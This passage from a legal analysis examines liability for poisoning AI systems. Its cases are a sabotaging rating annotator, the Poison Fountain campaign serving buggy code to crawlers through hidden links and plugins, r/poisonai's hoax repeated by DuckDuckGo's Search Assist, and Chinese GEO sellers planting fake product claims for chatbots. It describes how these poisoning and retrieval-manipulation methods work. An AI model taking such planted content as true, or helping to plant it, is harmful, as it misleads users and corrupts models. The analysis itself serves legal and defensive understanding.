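The developer has to prove that these ratings caused the expense. The annotator would point out that many other people had rated answers for the same model. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* quotes a Google statement describing its raters' scores as "one of many aggregated data points", and a similar statement from the developer would help the annotator's defence. The developer also can't recover costs it could reasonably have avoided. Ratings usually come in late in training, so if the developer could have gone back to a saved copy of the model and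 repeated the last stage for $150,000, it would lose the other $1.85 million of its claim.

Foreseeability would probably reduce the claim much further. Under *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a party in breach pays only for losses that follow naturally from the breach, or that both sides could have had in mind when they made the contract. In that case, a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft to the engineers who were to copy it. The mill's owners couldn't recover the profits they lost while it stood idle, because the court found that the carrier had no reason to know the mill would stop without the part. An annotator knows that the ratings will train a model, but someone who doesn't know the client's name can hardly be expected to foresee that one person's ratings might force a $2 million retraining.

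Even if the contract warned of that risk, the developer might not recover the full $2 million. The *Restatement* allows a court to limit damages for a foreseeable loss if they would be disproportionate, and $2 million is 400 times the annotator's fee. A more realistic award would cover the ordinary cost of correcting the work. If the developer paid someone else $5,000 to redo the ratings and spent $15,000 on staff time finding and removing the bad ones, it could recover $20,000. It couldn't also recover the $5,000 it originally paid the annotator, because it would then have the new ratings for free.

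A liability cap might reduce this further. If the contract limited each side's liability to the fees paid, the developer would get $5,000. An intermediary that writes its own standard contract is more likely to cap its liability to the worker than the worker's liability to it, but some caps protect both. California doesn't let people use a contract to escape liability for fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court applied that ban to caps as well as complete exclusions. It also held that the ban doesn't cover a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one, so the cap would apply unless the annotator had also broken a legal duty outside the contract.

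The developer therefore has a strong reason to allege fraud, arguing that the annotator presented every batch of ratings as an honest opinion while knowing it was false. A successful fraud claim would defeat the liability cap, allow punitive damages and let the developer seek losses unforeseen when the contract was made. The developer would still have to show that the ratings caused those losses, and judges are wary of claimants who relabel a broken promise as fraud. A message to a friend about sabotaging the model would be much stronger evidence against an annotator than consistently wrong ratings alone.

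Even if a court awarded the whole $2 million, the developer would be unlikely to collect it. US federal law generally lets an ordinary creditor take no more than a quarter of a worker's take-home pay. For someone who takes home $40,000 a year, that is $10,000 a year, so the $2 million would take 200 years to collect, ignoring interest, and the $20,000 award would take two. Bankruptcy would normally wipe out the contract debt but not a debt for fraud. Many annotators earn far less than $40,000. Stanford HAI's *Exploring Complex Ethical Challenges Data Annotation* describes a researcher who received $100 an hour when she tried the work for OpenAI but had read reports of contractors elsewhere getting $1 to $2. Suing such a low-paid contractor in another country would cost more than it could bring in.

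The developer would do better to claim against the intermediary, which has more money than the annotator and can hardly deny knowing how bad training data affects a model. If the intermediary had warranted the ratings and capped its liability at $500,000, the developer could recover up to that amount, provided the contract didn't exclude retraining costs. The intermediary could then claim against the annotator, but its prospects of recovery would be as poor as the developer's.

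Catching the annotator early would be cheaper for the intermediary, which could hide 20 questions with agreed answers among every 1,000. An annotator who reversed every rating would get all 20 wrong, but one who reversed only one rating in twenty would get about one wrong, which looks like an ordinary mistake.

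## Public campaigns to damage AI models: Poison Fountain and r/poisonai

The organisers of Poison Fountain, a campaign launched in January 2026, announced on its website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". According to Futurism, they agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species. An unnamed insider told The Register that nobody could now stop a technology that had spread worldwide, and that the remaining option was "weapons". The insider also said that the members, who are anonymous too, work for major American AI companies.

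A declaration like this gives a prosecutor evidence of intent, which most poisoning cases lack, but it doesn't prove that anyone damaged a model. The Reddit group r/poisonai did have a visible effect, getting a search engine to show users the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies, but it probably did so without changing any model.

### What Poison Fountain offers website owners

Website owners who join Poison Fountain hide the campaign's links in their pages, and a crawler that follows one reaches what the organisers call "a practically endless stream of poisoned training data". The campaign supplies this data, which is computer code with bugs in it. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* describes the logic errors as subtle, so a filter that catches random text might miss them.

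The organisers took encouragement from research showing that a little bad data can do a lot of harm, apparently including Anthropic's 250-document experiment. That experiment offers little support for their plan. The researchers trained models of up to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is very different from making a model write worse code for everyone.

Other programmers have built tools for the campaign. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for internet forums, adds hidden links to every page shown to visitors who haven't logged in. By default, it also uses robots.txt to mark the poisoned pages as off limits to crawlers, so it should affect only crawlers that ignore the file. *Miasma* fetches the campaign's data and serves it through a website's own server. Its developers deny any affiliation with Poison Fountain and warn that they can't guarantee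 the data is safe.

### How a joke about rabies reached a search engine

Reddit users created r/poisonai in January 2026, and by August it had about 46,000 followers. Members post absurd stories as if they were news. The Tom's Guide article *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* quotes one post announcing that US regulators had ruled vanilla soy lattes to be "legally three bean soup".

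In the rabies story, JD Vance, the vice president, bit Trump after Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, promised that the bite would bring superpowers. One post gave Vance's age as 205 and attributed the medical advice to an article Kennedy had written in red crayon on a restaurant colouring sheet, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The website WKNA49 then retold the story in the style of a news report. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes WKNA49 as a fake news site that seems to run largely on AI.

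In late June, Search Assist, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI answer feature, told users that both men were dead. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that Search Assist cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and fixed the result.

DuckDuckGo's false answer that Trump had died almost certainly came from retrieval, although AdNews wrote that the company's model had "absorbed" the story. DuckDuckGo explains on its help page that Search Assist scans the web and writes a short answer from what it finds. Trump's supposed death was dated June 7, less than three weeks before the reports about the answer. Dellinger (2026) notes in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* that DuckDuckGo relies on models from other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI,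 yet was able to correct the answer itself.

404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes experiments at Cornell University in which as few as 13 words in a retrieved comment could change an AI agent's answer. In one, a sentence added to a comment about food in Austin led the agent to recommend a particular Mexican restaurant.

### No evidence yet of a damaged model

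Neither campaign is known to have changed a trained model, though their material could in principle get into training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines poison posted in public discussion areas on other people's websites and develops a way to estimate how much survives crawling and filtering. It concludes that such attacks are feasible, but it does not show that a joke from r/poisonai or a bug from Poison Fountain ended up in a commercial model.

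Poisoned data may do little damage even if it gets into the training set. In *Train in Vain* (2026), researchers further trained code-writing models on deliberately altered data, and the models became clearly worse once the altered code made up 10% of the total. An activist campaign is unlikely to supply a tenth of the code a large developer collects. The comparison is rough, because the altered code still worked, whereas Poison Fountain's contains errors. A developer may also undo some of the damage unknowingly. A researcher told Nolan (2025) of preliminary evidence that further training on clean data weakens the effects of poison.

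To find that a model was trained on a particular page, a court would need better evidence than the page's presence in a public web archive. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab's investigation of pro-Russian propaganda in training data, makes this point about Common Crawl, a free collection that many developers use. Meta, for example, filters the material it collects before training, so an archived page may never reach the model. The investigators therefore gave one of Meta's models the first sentence of a known article to see whether it would complete the rest from memory. This test would probably work less well on Poison Fountain, because models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and Poison Fountain's endless stream need not repeat itself.

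### What a declared aim proves

Poison Fountain's organisers would have trouble denying the "conscious purpose" that *Pulte Homes* requires for the damage offence in the US hacking statute. They could still argue that making a model worse doesn't damage a computer, that the crawler fetched the data itself, or that no model was affected.

Their declaration makes the last argument much less useful in a criminal case. To prove an attempt, a prosecutor must show intent and a substantial step towards the crime, but not actual damage. Serving bad code to crawlers for months looks like a substantial step. It is normally no defence that the plan was bound to fail for a reason the defendant didn't know about, such as a good filter. An attempt can carry the ten-year maximum if the completed offence would have caused at least $5,000 of loss.

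A developer suing for money gets less out of the declaration, because a threat on a website is not a loss.

The members of r/poisonai also have a better defence on intent. Tom's Guide describes their mission as showing how readily AI models present falsehoods as fact. Someone who posts about three bean soup to embarrass a chatbot may not want to damage it, despite the group's name. The rabies story did not change the underlying models, so a prosecutor would have to argue that one wrong answer impaired Search Assist, a system designed to summarise whatever it found.

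### Organisers and participants

Poison Fountain's organisers face more legal risk than the website owners who help them, partly because the organisers' own server sends the bad code when a crawler follows a hidden link. A prosecutor could charge the organisers with attempting the offence themselves. With *Miasma*, the website owner's server passes on the data, so the owner looks more like the main offender and the organisers more like suppliers.

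Prosecutors could also allege a conspiracy, which is an agreement to commit a crime. The agreement can be informal, and the conspirators don't have to succeed. In federal cases, a conspirator may be guilty of crimes that other members foreseeably commit to further the plan, so a small website owner who joined could be held responsible for the whole campaign.

But copying a link from a website isn't obviously an agreement with everyone else who copied it. In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), a single broker arranged fraudulent loans for many people who mostly had no connection with one another. The Supreme Court held that the government had proved several small conspiracies, not one large one. The website owners who take part in Poison Fountain seem similar to those borrowers. Members of r/poisonai cooperate much more openly, since they embellish each other's stories, but their agreement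 matters only if its object is a crime.

Aiding and abetting requires no agreement, but someone must commit or attempt the crime, and the helper must intend to help bring it about. The plugin's developer could say that the purpose was to punish crawlers that ignore robots.txt. A forum owner could say the same, more convincingly if they left the robots.txt instruction switched on. *Miasma*'s disclaimer would help its developers deny conspiring with Poison Fountain, but it would help them less against a charge of aiding, because the software uses the campaign's data by default.

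British law is harder on people who supply tools or encourage others. It is an offence to supply a program for computer misuse, a charge that tarpit writers also risk. The Serious Crime Act 2007 also makes it a crime to encourage or assist an offence, even if nobody goes on to commit it. An organiser in Britain could therefore be guilty before any website added the link, if using it would be an offence under the Computer Misuse Act.

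### Free speech and its limits

American campaigners would rely on the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. It also limits private lawsuits, because a court that awards damages for speech is using state power.

Congress would struggle to ban people from posting false stories merely because an AI model might repeat them as fact, since the Constitution protects many lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a statute against lying about military decorations. Prosecutors had used it to charge Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board who falsely claimed at a public meeting to have won the Medal of Honor. The four justices in the leading opinion refused to treat false statements as a general exception to free speech, though they accepted that the law may punish particular kinds of harmful lie, such as fraud, perjury and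 defamation.

*Alvarez* helps Poison Fountain less than it helps r/poisonai. The leading opinion relied partly on the idea that people can answer a lie with the truth. Anyone can read r/poisonai and point out that Trump is alive, but hardly anyone will answer code that only crawlers are meant to see. A prosecutor would also argue that the charge concerned the code's effect on a computer, not the falsity of any message.

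Courts have accepted that argument about software before. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that computer code is speech but upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from publishing a program for decrypting DVDs or knowingly linking to copies elsewhere. The precedent is unfavorable to a campaign that mainly distributes links, but the magazine had broken a statute that specifically banned such programs, and no statute specifically bans poisoned data.

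The campaigners' right to argue for poisoning is much stronger. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction for advocating violence. He had talked about possible "revengeance" at a rally. The Court held that the state can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing "imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. An essay urging programmers to poison AI models at some point, or a Reddit post praising those who do, falls well short of that standard.

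The protection weakens when advocacy turns into practical help. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the families of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed in detail. The publisher conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it had intended to help criminals, and the appeals court let the lawsuit continue. Bad code is far less serious than murder, but Poison Fountain also combines practical help with a stated wish for others to do harm. A judge could protect its manifesto while allowing a case over its data.

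### Trespass to chattels

A developer that can't meet the hacking statute's requirements could try trespass to chattels, the usual tort claim for interference with computers. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Over nearly two years, Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent as many as 35,000 employees six rounds of email criticising the company's treatment of its staff. He didn't breach Intel's security, and its computers kept working normally. Intel complained that employees had wasted time reading the messages and technicians had wasted time trying to block them.

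Intel lost by four votes to three. The majority held that the tort doesn't cover a message that "neither damages the recipient computer system nor impairs its functioning". The content of Hamidi's emails distracted employees, but that distraction didn't hurt the computers. The cost of blocking the emails didn't count as harm either, because it would be circular to prove harm only by pointing to the steps taken to prevent it.

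Under *Hamidi*, most claims against r/poisonai would fail. DuckDuckGo's computers worked as usual, and the harm was to the company's reputation and to anyone who believed the answer. A claim by a developer that only had to filter out Poison Fountain's code would fail too. A developer whose model had become worse at programming would have a better case, since the damage would be to the model itself rather than to readers' feelings or working hours. The developer would still have to persuade a court that a trained model is the kind of property the tort protects and that the campaigners interfered with it, even though the developer's own software did the training.

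Developers might hesitate to ask for a broad version of this tort because websites have used it against crawlers. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a judge ordered Bidder's Edge to stop crawling eBay's auctions, even though its requests used only a small part of eBay's capacity. The judge worried that other companies would do the same if Bidder's Edge could continue.

### Interference with business

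Suppose a software company cancels its subscription to an AI coding assistant because the assistant keeps producing the same bug. The assistant's developer could claim that Poison Fountain interfered with its contract with that customer or with its prospects of future sales. The developer would have to identify the customer and show that the campaigners wanted to disrupt such relationships or knew that disruption was almost certain. The campaign's declaration would help prove the second point, although its organisers may never have heard of the customer.

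To recover for lost future sales in California, a developer must also show that the defendant's conduct was wrongful for some other reason, such as being a crime or another tort. Otherwise a rival that won customers by cutting its prices would be liable. The claim therefore can't succeed if the developer's claims under the hacking statute and in trespass have both failed, but it could increase the damages if one of them succeeded.

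### Defamation of people in the stories

People named in a false story could sue for defamation without proving anything about computers. American courts have mostly held that wrongly reporting a person's death is not defamatory in itself, because dying is not shameful. Kennedy would have a stronger claim than Trump, since the story had him giving dangerous and foolish medical advice.

Public officials must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted its truth. That rule normally protects defendants, but members of r/poisonai know their stories are false because they invent them. Their defence is that no reasonable reader would take the posts as fact, and the vice president's stated age of 205 supports this. A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that the company had taken no action against the group "because it is clearly satire".

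That defence gets weaker as others repeat the story. WKNA49 left out much of the absurdity, and Search Assist presented the deaths as fact. American law can hold the original author responsible for repetition they should have expected, and this group exists to get AI models to repeat its posts. A claimant could argue that the post, though a joke for human readers, was also a plain falsehood aimed at machines. But courts have always asked how a reasonable person would understand the words, and asking how a badly designed search tool would understand them would be a large change.

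A private person would have a stronger claim than a politician. If a member of the group wrote in an ordinary tone that a named dentist in Ohio had infected three patients, readers would not recognise it as a joke, and the dentist would normally have to prove only carelessness. The dentist would have to sue the writer, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects Reddit and the group's volunteer moderators from being treated as the publishers of what other users write.

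### Negligence towards people who trust the answer

A poisoned coding assistant might write an invoicing program with a hidden bug that makes a small shop undercharge its customers by $30,000. The shop would probably lose a negligence claim against Poison Fountain, because its loss is purely financial.

If the same bug sent an ambulance to the wrong address and a patient died, that obstacle would disappear. The campaigners would then argue that they owed the patient no duty, and they could cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people in that case needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to pick and eat wild mushrooms. The court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. But unlike Poison Fountain, which distributes errors on purpose, the publisher had distributed someone else's honest mistake. The *Restatement of Torts* recognises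 liability for knowingly false statements that create a risk of physical harm, sometimes even to people who never heard them. A court would have to stretch that rule to cover a bug, because a bug is not exactly a statement.

The campaigners would also blame the developer for failing to filter the code and the ambulance service for failing to test it. Other people's carelessness doesn't necessarily excuse a defendant who should have expected it. Poison Fountain's plan works only if developers miss the bugs, so its organisers could hardly call the developer's failure unforeseeable. They could more plausibly argue that the ambulance service should not have relied on untested code.

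### Five thousand contributors and a $10 million loss

All of these claims require proof that a particular defendant caused the harm. Suppose 5,000 website owners each add the same amount of bad code to a training set, and the developer spends $10 million repairing the model. Under the usual test, a defendant caused the loss only if it would not have happened without the defendant's act. Each owner can truthfully say the loss would have happened anyway, because removing one website would leave 99.98% of the bad code in place. Under that test, none of the owners is liable, although together they caused the whole loss.

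Maryland's highest court faced this problem in *Woodyear v. Schaefer* (1881). It sided with a mill owner who had sued one of many people polluting a stream with blood from slaughterhouses, even though one slaughterhouse's share might have been harmless. The court compared the stream to a cup into which dozens of people each put a drop of poison. A court that took this view could order a website owner to remove the links. But if it divided the damages equally, each owner would owe $2,000, less than the developer would spend on the lawsuit and below the $5,000 minimum under the hacking statute.

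The developer would do better to argue that the defendants acted together. People who carry out a common plan to commit a tort can each be liable for all of the harm, so the developer could claim the full $10 million from the organisers, or from one wealthy participant, without tracing anyone's share. The Supreme Court limited this approach for political movements in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). White merchants in Mississippi had sued over a boycott by Black residents in which some people used violence and threats. The Court held that taking part in the boycott didn't make a person liable for the violence. To hold someone liable for belonging to a group, a plaintiff must prove that the group had unlawful goals and that the member specifically intended to further them. Poison Fountain's declaration might prove this against its organisers, but a forum owner who installed a plugin to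 hinder badly behaved crawlers could reasonably deny having that intent.

Even if the developer proved a common plan, it would still have to prove that the campaign's code had harmed the model. The web is full of bad code that people wrote by accident. The developer could train two smaller models, one with the campaign's pages and one without, and compare how well they program, but it would first have to find the pages. That is fairly easy when the code comes directly from Poison Fountain's server, but harder when *Miasma* relays it through hundreds of unrelated websites. A developer that could identify the pages reliably could also have filtered them out, and the defendants would ask why it hadn't.

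### Is poisoning civil disobedience?

Three academics at Monash University, in an article republished by Stuff, argue that data poisoning may be ethical even if it's illegal. They place it in a tradition that includes Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat and hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls. They suggest that poisoning could be a justified form of civil disobedience if governments let AI companies damage people's privacy, work and creative rights. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who thought such disobedience could help stabilise a constitutional system.

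Poison Fountain does not easily fit Rawls's definition of civil disobedience, which describes a public act by people who appeal to their fellow citizens' sense of justice and accept the legal consequences. Rosa Parks sat in full view and was arrested under her own name, while Poison Fountain's organisers are anonymous and hide their links. The members of r/poisonai are more open about what they do, but they may not be breaking any law.

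A conscientious motive would rarely lead to an acquittal. American defendants can sometimes argue that they broke the law to prevent a greater evil. But in *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected this defence from people who had disrupted a tax office to protest against US policy in El Salvador, because they had broken a law other than the one they objected to. Campaigners who violated a hacking statute to protest against AI would be in the same position. Motive can matter more at sentencing. In *R v Jones* (2006), a British case about protesters who broke into military bases before the Iraq war, Lord Hoffmann described a convention under which protesters act with a sense of proportion and accept their punishment, and the authorities respond with restraint.

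Poisoning is difficult to keep proportionate because its organisers can't choose who gets the bad answers. The Monash academics acknowledge that people trust AI too much and that poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist. The Cornell researchers tested their planted comments in a simulation because they considered publishing them on the live web "ethically unacceptable". TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that specialised models in hospitals and banks may be easier to poison than the big chatbots, since they often learn from narrower data with fewer checks.

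Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, doubts that such attacks amount to resistance. He argues that tools that protect one artist's pictures leave the AI industry largely unchanged, and that an effective attack would have to make AI useless for at least some of its most critical purposes. If he is right, a campaign will probably fail unless it also hurts people who had no part in the dispute. The hotel workers' sabotage was milder for bystanders, because a guest would notice salt in the sugar bowl at the first sip, while a shopkeeper might use a faulty invoicing program for months before noticing.

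## Planting false product claims for chatbots to repeat: China's crackdown

Marketers who plant false claims need chatbots to keep working and people to keep trusting them, whereas activist poisoners want the models to fail. The marketers also hope to profit from the false claims, so advertising, competition and fraud law can apply. The best-documented enforcement so far is in China. On March 15, 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV used its annual consumer-rights programme to expose companies that sell influence over chatbots' answers. Regulators fined at least two such companies over the following months. Neither fine seems to have depended on proof that anyone had changed a trained model.

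### The Apollo-9 wristband

According to CCTV's account of its test in 环球网's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?*, an industry insider bought a program called Liqing GEO on a shopping site. GEO stands for generative engine optimization, which means getting AI systems to mention or recommend something. The insider made up a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black-hole-level" battery life. The program wrote more than ten promotional articles about it, adding customer feedback and a score that ranked it first in its industry. It then posted two of the articles through social-media accounts the insider had prepared.

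Two hours later the insider asked a chatbot about the Apollo-9. The chatbot repeated the invented features from one of that morning's articles and recommended the wristband for older people and health enthusiasts. This was not very surprising, since the question named the product and presumably only planted pages mentioned it.

In the next, harder test, the insider used the program to publish 11 articles over three days: eight "expert reviews", two industry rankings and one user review. When he asked chatbots to recommend a smart health wristband without naming one, two placed the Apollo-9 near the top of their recommendations. CCTV did not report how many chatbots or questions failed to produce a recommendation for it, so the test shows that the method can work but not how often.

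*Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that ByteDance said its chatbot Doubao was unaffected by such systems. Alibaba said only that the systems had not affected the core reasoning of its Qwen model. That may well be true, but a model can reason correctly from a false page and still recommend a wristband that doesn't exist.

### How the trade works

A GEO seller and its client agree on which chatbots to target and which questions customers are likely to ask. The seller turns the client's brochures into articles, pays to place them online, and asks the chatbots those questions before and after the articles appear. If the brand was missing from the earlier answers and appears in the later ones, the seller has delivered what it promised, according to an industry official who spoke to 北京青年报. Many clients are small or new brands that can't afford large advertising campaigns.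 Makers of health products and cosmetics are also keen to use the service, because their profit margins are high.

One seller told the newspaper that it paid news websites for some placements because chatbots give those sites more weight. The seller used social-media accounts for bulk posting and for material that news sites wouldn't accept. 数据猿's *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓* (2026) found annual packages advertised at 6,000 and 7,800 yuan (roughly $1,000), often with a promised ranking.

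Much of this is ordinary marketing. A company may publish true information about its products and try to get chatbots to repeat it, and 陈 and 朱 argue that even heavy repetition doesn't make true information unlawful. But the operator of Liqing GEO told CCTV's reporter that everyone in the business was "poisoning". He said that a company that was at best first in Beijing would want to call itself first in northern China, and that a company that couldn't raise its own ranking could pay to smear a rival.

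The Apollo-9 answers appeared so quickly that they almost certainly came from retrieval, as with Germain's hot-dog stunt. Another seller told CCTV that chatbots' algorithms changed every week, so he had to keep supplying new articles to hold a client's position. This also suggests retrieval, because claims that had become part of a trained model should have lasted longer.

Models could still pick up the false claims in later training. Lian Yunbo, the AI specialist quoted earlier, told 北京青年报 about a "synthetic consensus", in which chatbots retrieve AI-written articles, other pages repeat the chatbots' answers, and developers train new models on all of it. A claim that came from one seller then seems to have many independent sources. None of the Chinese cases has shown this happening.

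### Two fines of 50,000 yuan

Cheng notes that China has no regulations specific to GEO. According to GALA's lawyers' guide, *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, the March programme often precedes enforcement campaigns, and most authorities and commentators think existing law already covers the abuses. The main statutes are the Advertising Law and the Anti-Unfair Competition Law.

In May 2026, officials from the Chaoyang district market regulator visited Beijing Baifu Technology, a GEO seller, and found six plaques on the office wall with titles such as "most influential brand in China's GEO industry". The company had bought them for 2,400 yuan, and the bodies named on them were not legally registered. Its website also showed an invented AI search result that gave Baifu a score of 99.6, a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate. According to 每日经济新闻's *6块荣誉牌匾是假的，“市场占有率49%”也是假的，百付科技被罚5万元并道歉*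 (2026), Baifu had adapted the figures from competitors' publicity and paid intermediaries to spread them so that chatbots would rank it higher.

The regulator ordered Baifu to stop and fined it 50,000 yuan, about $7,000. It applied Article 9 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which bans false or misleading commercial claims about matters such as quality, sales, customer reviews and awards. It also cited several provisions of the 2024 rules on unfair competition online. Baifu apologised but said the case concerned only its own publicity and had not harmed any client.

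That was largely correct. Investigators found that Baifu used chatbots to write articles for its clients, promised the clients a place in the top three or five, and didn't check whether the articles were true. But the false claims the investigators described in detail were mostly about Baifu itself, so it remains unclear whether a seller breaks the law by passing on a client's false claim without checking it.

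In October the Shenzhen market regulator fined a small GEO company the same amount, 50,000 yuan. DoNews' *深圳一GEO服务商因编造虚假排名被罚5万元* (2026) reports that the company used an analysis program to work out what chatbots were likely to pick up, then posted invented industry scores on social media to make its clients more visible. The regulator treated this as false advertising under Article 9 and Article 8 of the online rules. This case is closer to the Apollo-9 test because the invented scores served the company's clients.

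Article 9 violations can bring fines of up to 1 million yuan, or 2 million in serious cases, so both companies were punished lightly. A seller could recover 50,000 yuan by selling the 6,000-yuan package to nine clients. The Advertising Law, which applies when the false claim is an advertisement, generally sets the fine at three to five times the advertising fee. For one 6,000-yuan package that would be 18,000 to 30,000 yuan, but if the fee is unknown or obviously too low, the fine starts at 200,000. The law also requires advertisements to be recognisable as such, so a paid ranking that reaches users as a chatbot's own advice would seem to break that rule even if every word is true.

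### The court in Wuxi and "data pollution"

The civil judgment over AI-written reviews, which awarded 3,000 yuan, came from a district court in Wuxi. China's Supreme People's Court published it on September 9, 2026 as a "typical case", which guides lower courts but doesn't bind them. The claimant and defendant both sold inventory-management software. The defendant combined the Chinese term for such software with the names of competing products and had AI turn the combinations into article titles such as "How good is A's inventory software?". AI then wrote an article for each title, tens of thousands in all. A customer who searched for the claimant's product could land on the defendant's website instead.

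The court held that this took traffic and sales opportunities from the claimant. It also found that the articles had filled the internet with junk and caused "data pollution", according to 第一财经's *惩治利用AI引流等新型不正当竞争，最高法发典型案例* (2026). The judges used that phrase to describe clutter in search results, and the claimant was a competitor that had lost customers. A developer who quoted it in a poisoning case would be applying it to a different harm, damage to an AI model.

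In 央广网's *警惕套路！利用AI批量生成软文“搭车”引流被判侵权* (2026), Judge Li Hao compares the defendant to someone who pastes advertisements on every company's front door without asking. The defendant removed the articles before China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect, which may help explain the small award.

In another case in the same release, a Guangzhou court made a much larger award, ordering an electronics company to pay a delivery platform's operators 3 million yuan. The company had sold a device that let riders grab orders automatically, faster than other riders could by hand. Sales of the device had reached several million yuan, whereas the Wuxi claimant may have had little evidence of what each misdirected search had cost it.

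### Smears of carmakers and a security warning

On March 5, ten days before the broadcast, Shanghai police solved a criminal case over false stories about carmakers. The case is sometimes grouped with the crackdown on GEO, but none of the reports mentions chatbots. Two suspects, Liang and Guo, ran more than 4,000 social-media accounts from five computers and three virtual servers. Their AI rewriting tools could produce over 100 articles in five minutes, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The two published about 700,000 articles, drew 80 million views and made just over 80,000 yuan.

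OECD's *AI-Generated Fake News Targets Chinese Car Companies, Leading to Arrests* (2026) names Xiaomi, NIO and Volvo among the targets and gives the charge as illegal business operations. That offence normally carries up to five years in prison. Under a 2013 judicial interpretation, it can cover someone who knowingly publishes false information online for payment and gains at least 20,000 yuan. Liang and Guo passed that threshold, but their money seems to have come from web traffic, and their lawyers could argue that this isn't the same as charging a customer to publish. Police placed both under "criminal compulsory measures", which can mean detention or bail and is not a conviction. NIO said it would also sue for its losses, as Internet Info Agency reported in April.

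Most people who spread rumours about companies face much lighter penalties. In August 2026 China's Ministry of Public Security publicised 14 cases, mostly about cars, including fake crash videos made with AI. Thirteen ended in administrative penalties and one in criminal measures. The public-order law that the ministry cited allows up to ten days' detention and a fine of up to 1,000 yuan.

The Ministry of State Security gave the most alarming account of the problem in its notice of April 21, carried by 环球网. It warned that hostile foreign forces might use GEO to spread political rumours, that corrupted data could distort government decisions, and that false recommendations could lead people to buy dangerous products. It also described "model poisoning", in which someone tampers with a model directly so that certain keywords trigger false answers. The ministry named no foreign operation. It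 told AI companies to check their sources strictly and make them traceable, but the notice is a safety warning that creates no new offence and imposes no penalty.

### False advertising without proof that a chatbot repeated it

Chinese scholars have tried to work out where lawful promotion ends. In *论生成式引擎优化的经济法规制*, Fudan University law professor 葛 (2026) divides GEO into four types: optimising sources, covering the "long tail" of specific questions users might ask, controlling reputation, and intervening in the model. 葛 would judge each type by its truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality.

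The cases suggest how these categories could apply. A manufacturer that puts accurate specifications on its website is optimising a source and should face little legal risk. The Wuxi company's titles, phrased as questions, look like long-tail coverage, but tens of thousands of them would be hard to call proportionate. Smearing a rival is reputation control that fails the truthfulness test. Tampering directly with a model, which the security ministry warned about, would be intervention in the model, and it is hard to think of a legitimate commercial reason to do it without the developer's permission.

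陈 and 朱's view that false advertising needs no proof of an effect on a chatbot matters more in practice. Suppose a regulator asks a chatbot the same question 20 times and the invented ranking appears in seven answers. That could help show how far the claim had spread and how large the fine should be, but the company could have broken the law even if the ranking never appeared. This helps regulators, who can act on evidence from a company's website and invoices without knowing how the chatbot works.

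Disrupting an online service is a separate violation. To prove it, the authorities need evidence that someone used technical means to obstruct or damage the service; a wrong answer alone isn't enough. IT之家's *给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家 GEO 服务商被市场监管局处以 5 万元罚款* (2026) describes Baifu's invented figures as disrupting the normal operation of AI search. 陈 and 朱's analysis suggests caution about that description, since the reports about Baifu's figures show only false publicity that chatbots might pick up.

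A Chinese criminal case shows that false input can count as an attack on a computer system. In Xi'an, environmental officials stuffed cotton yarn into an air-quality station's sampling equipment so that it would report cleaner air. The court convicted them of damaging a computer information system, and the Supreme People's Court later made the decision a guiding case, which lower courts are expected to follow. The officials had corrupted the data before it reached the computer, much as a data poisoner does. But they had physically blocked equipment that the state used for official measurements, while a GEO seller publishes articles that a chatbot may not use.

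The hardest cases involve articles that are individually true. A wristband maker could publish 300 accurate articles about battery life and never mention that the blood-sugar readings are unreliable. 陈 and 朱 would judge whether the campaign as a whole systematically misleads people, though they accept that the existing rules don't make this easy. They would hold the client mainly responsible if it ordered or knowingly tolerated false claims. The GEO seller would also be liable if it invented the data or knew that the client wanted it to lie.

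### American rules on reviews and advertising

American marketers use similar methods. In 2026, moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit group about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts on peptides and hormone therapy. They said companies selling these products were posting there to influence chatbots (Koebler, 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*).

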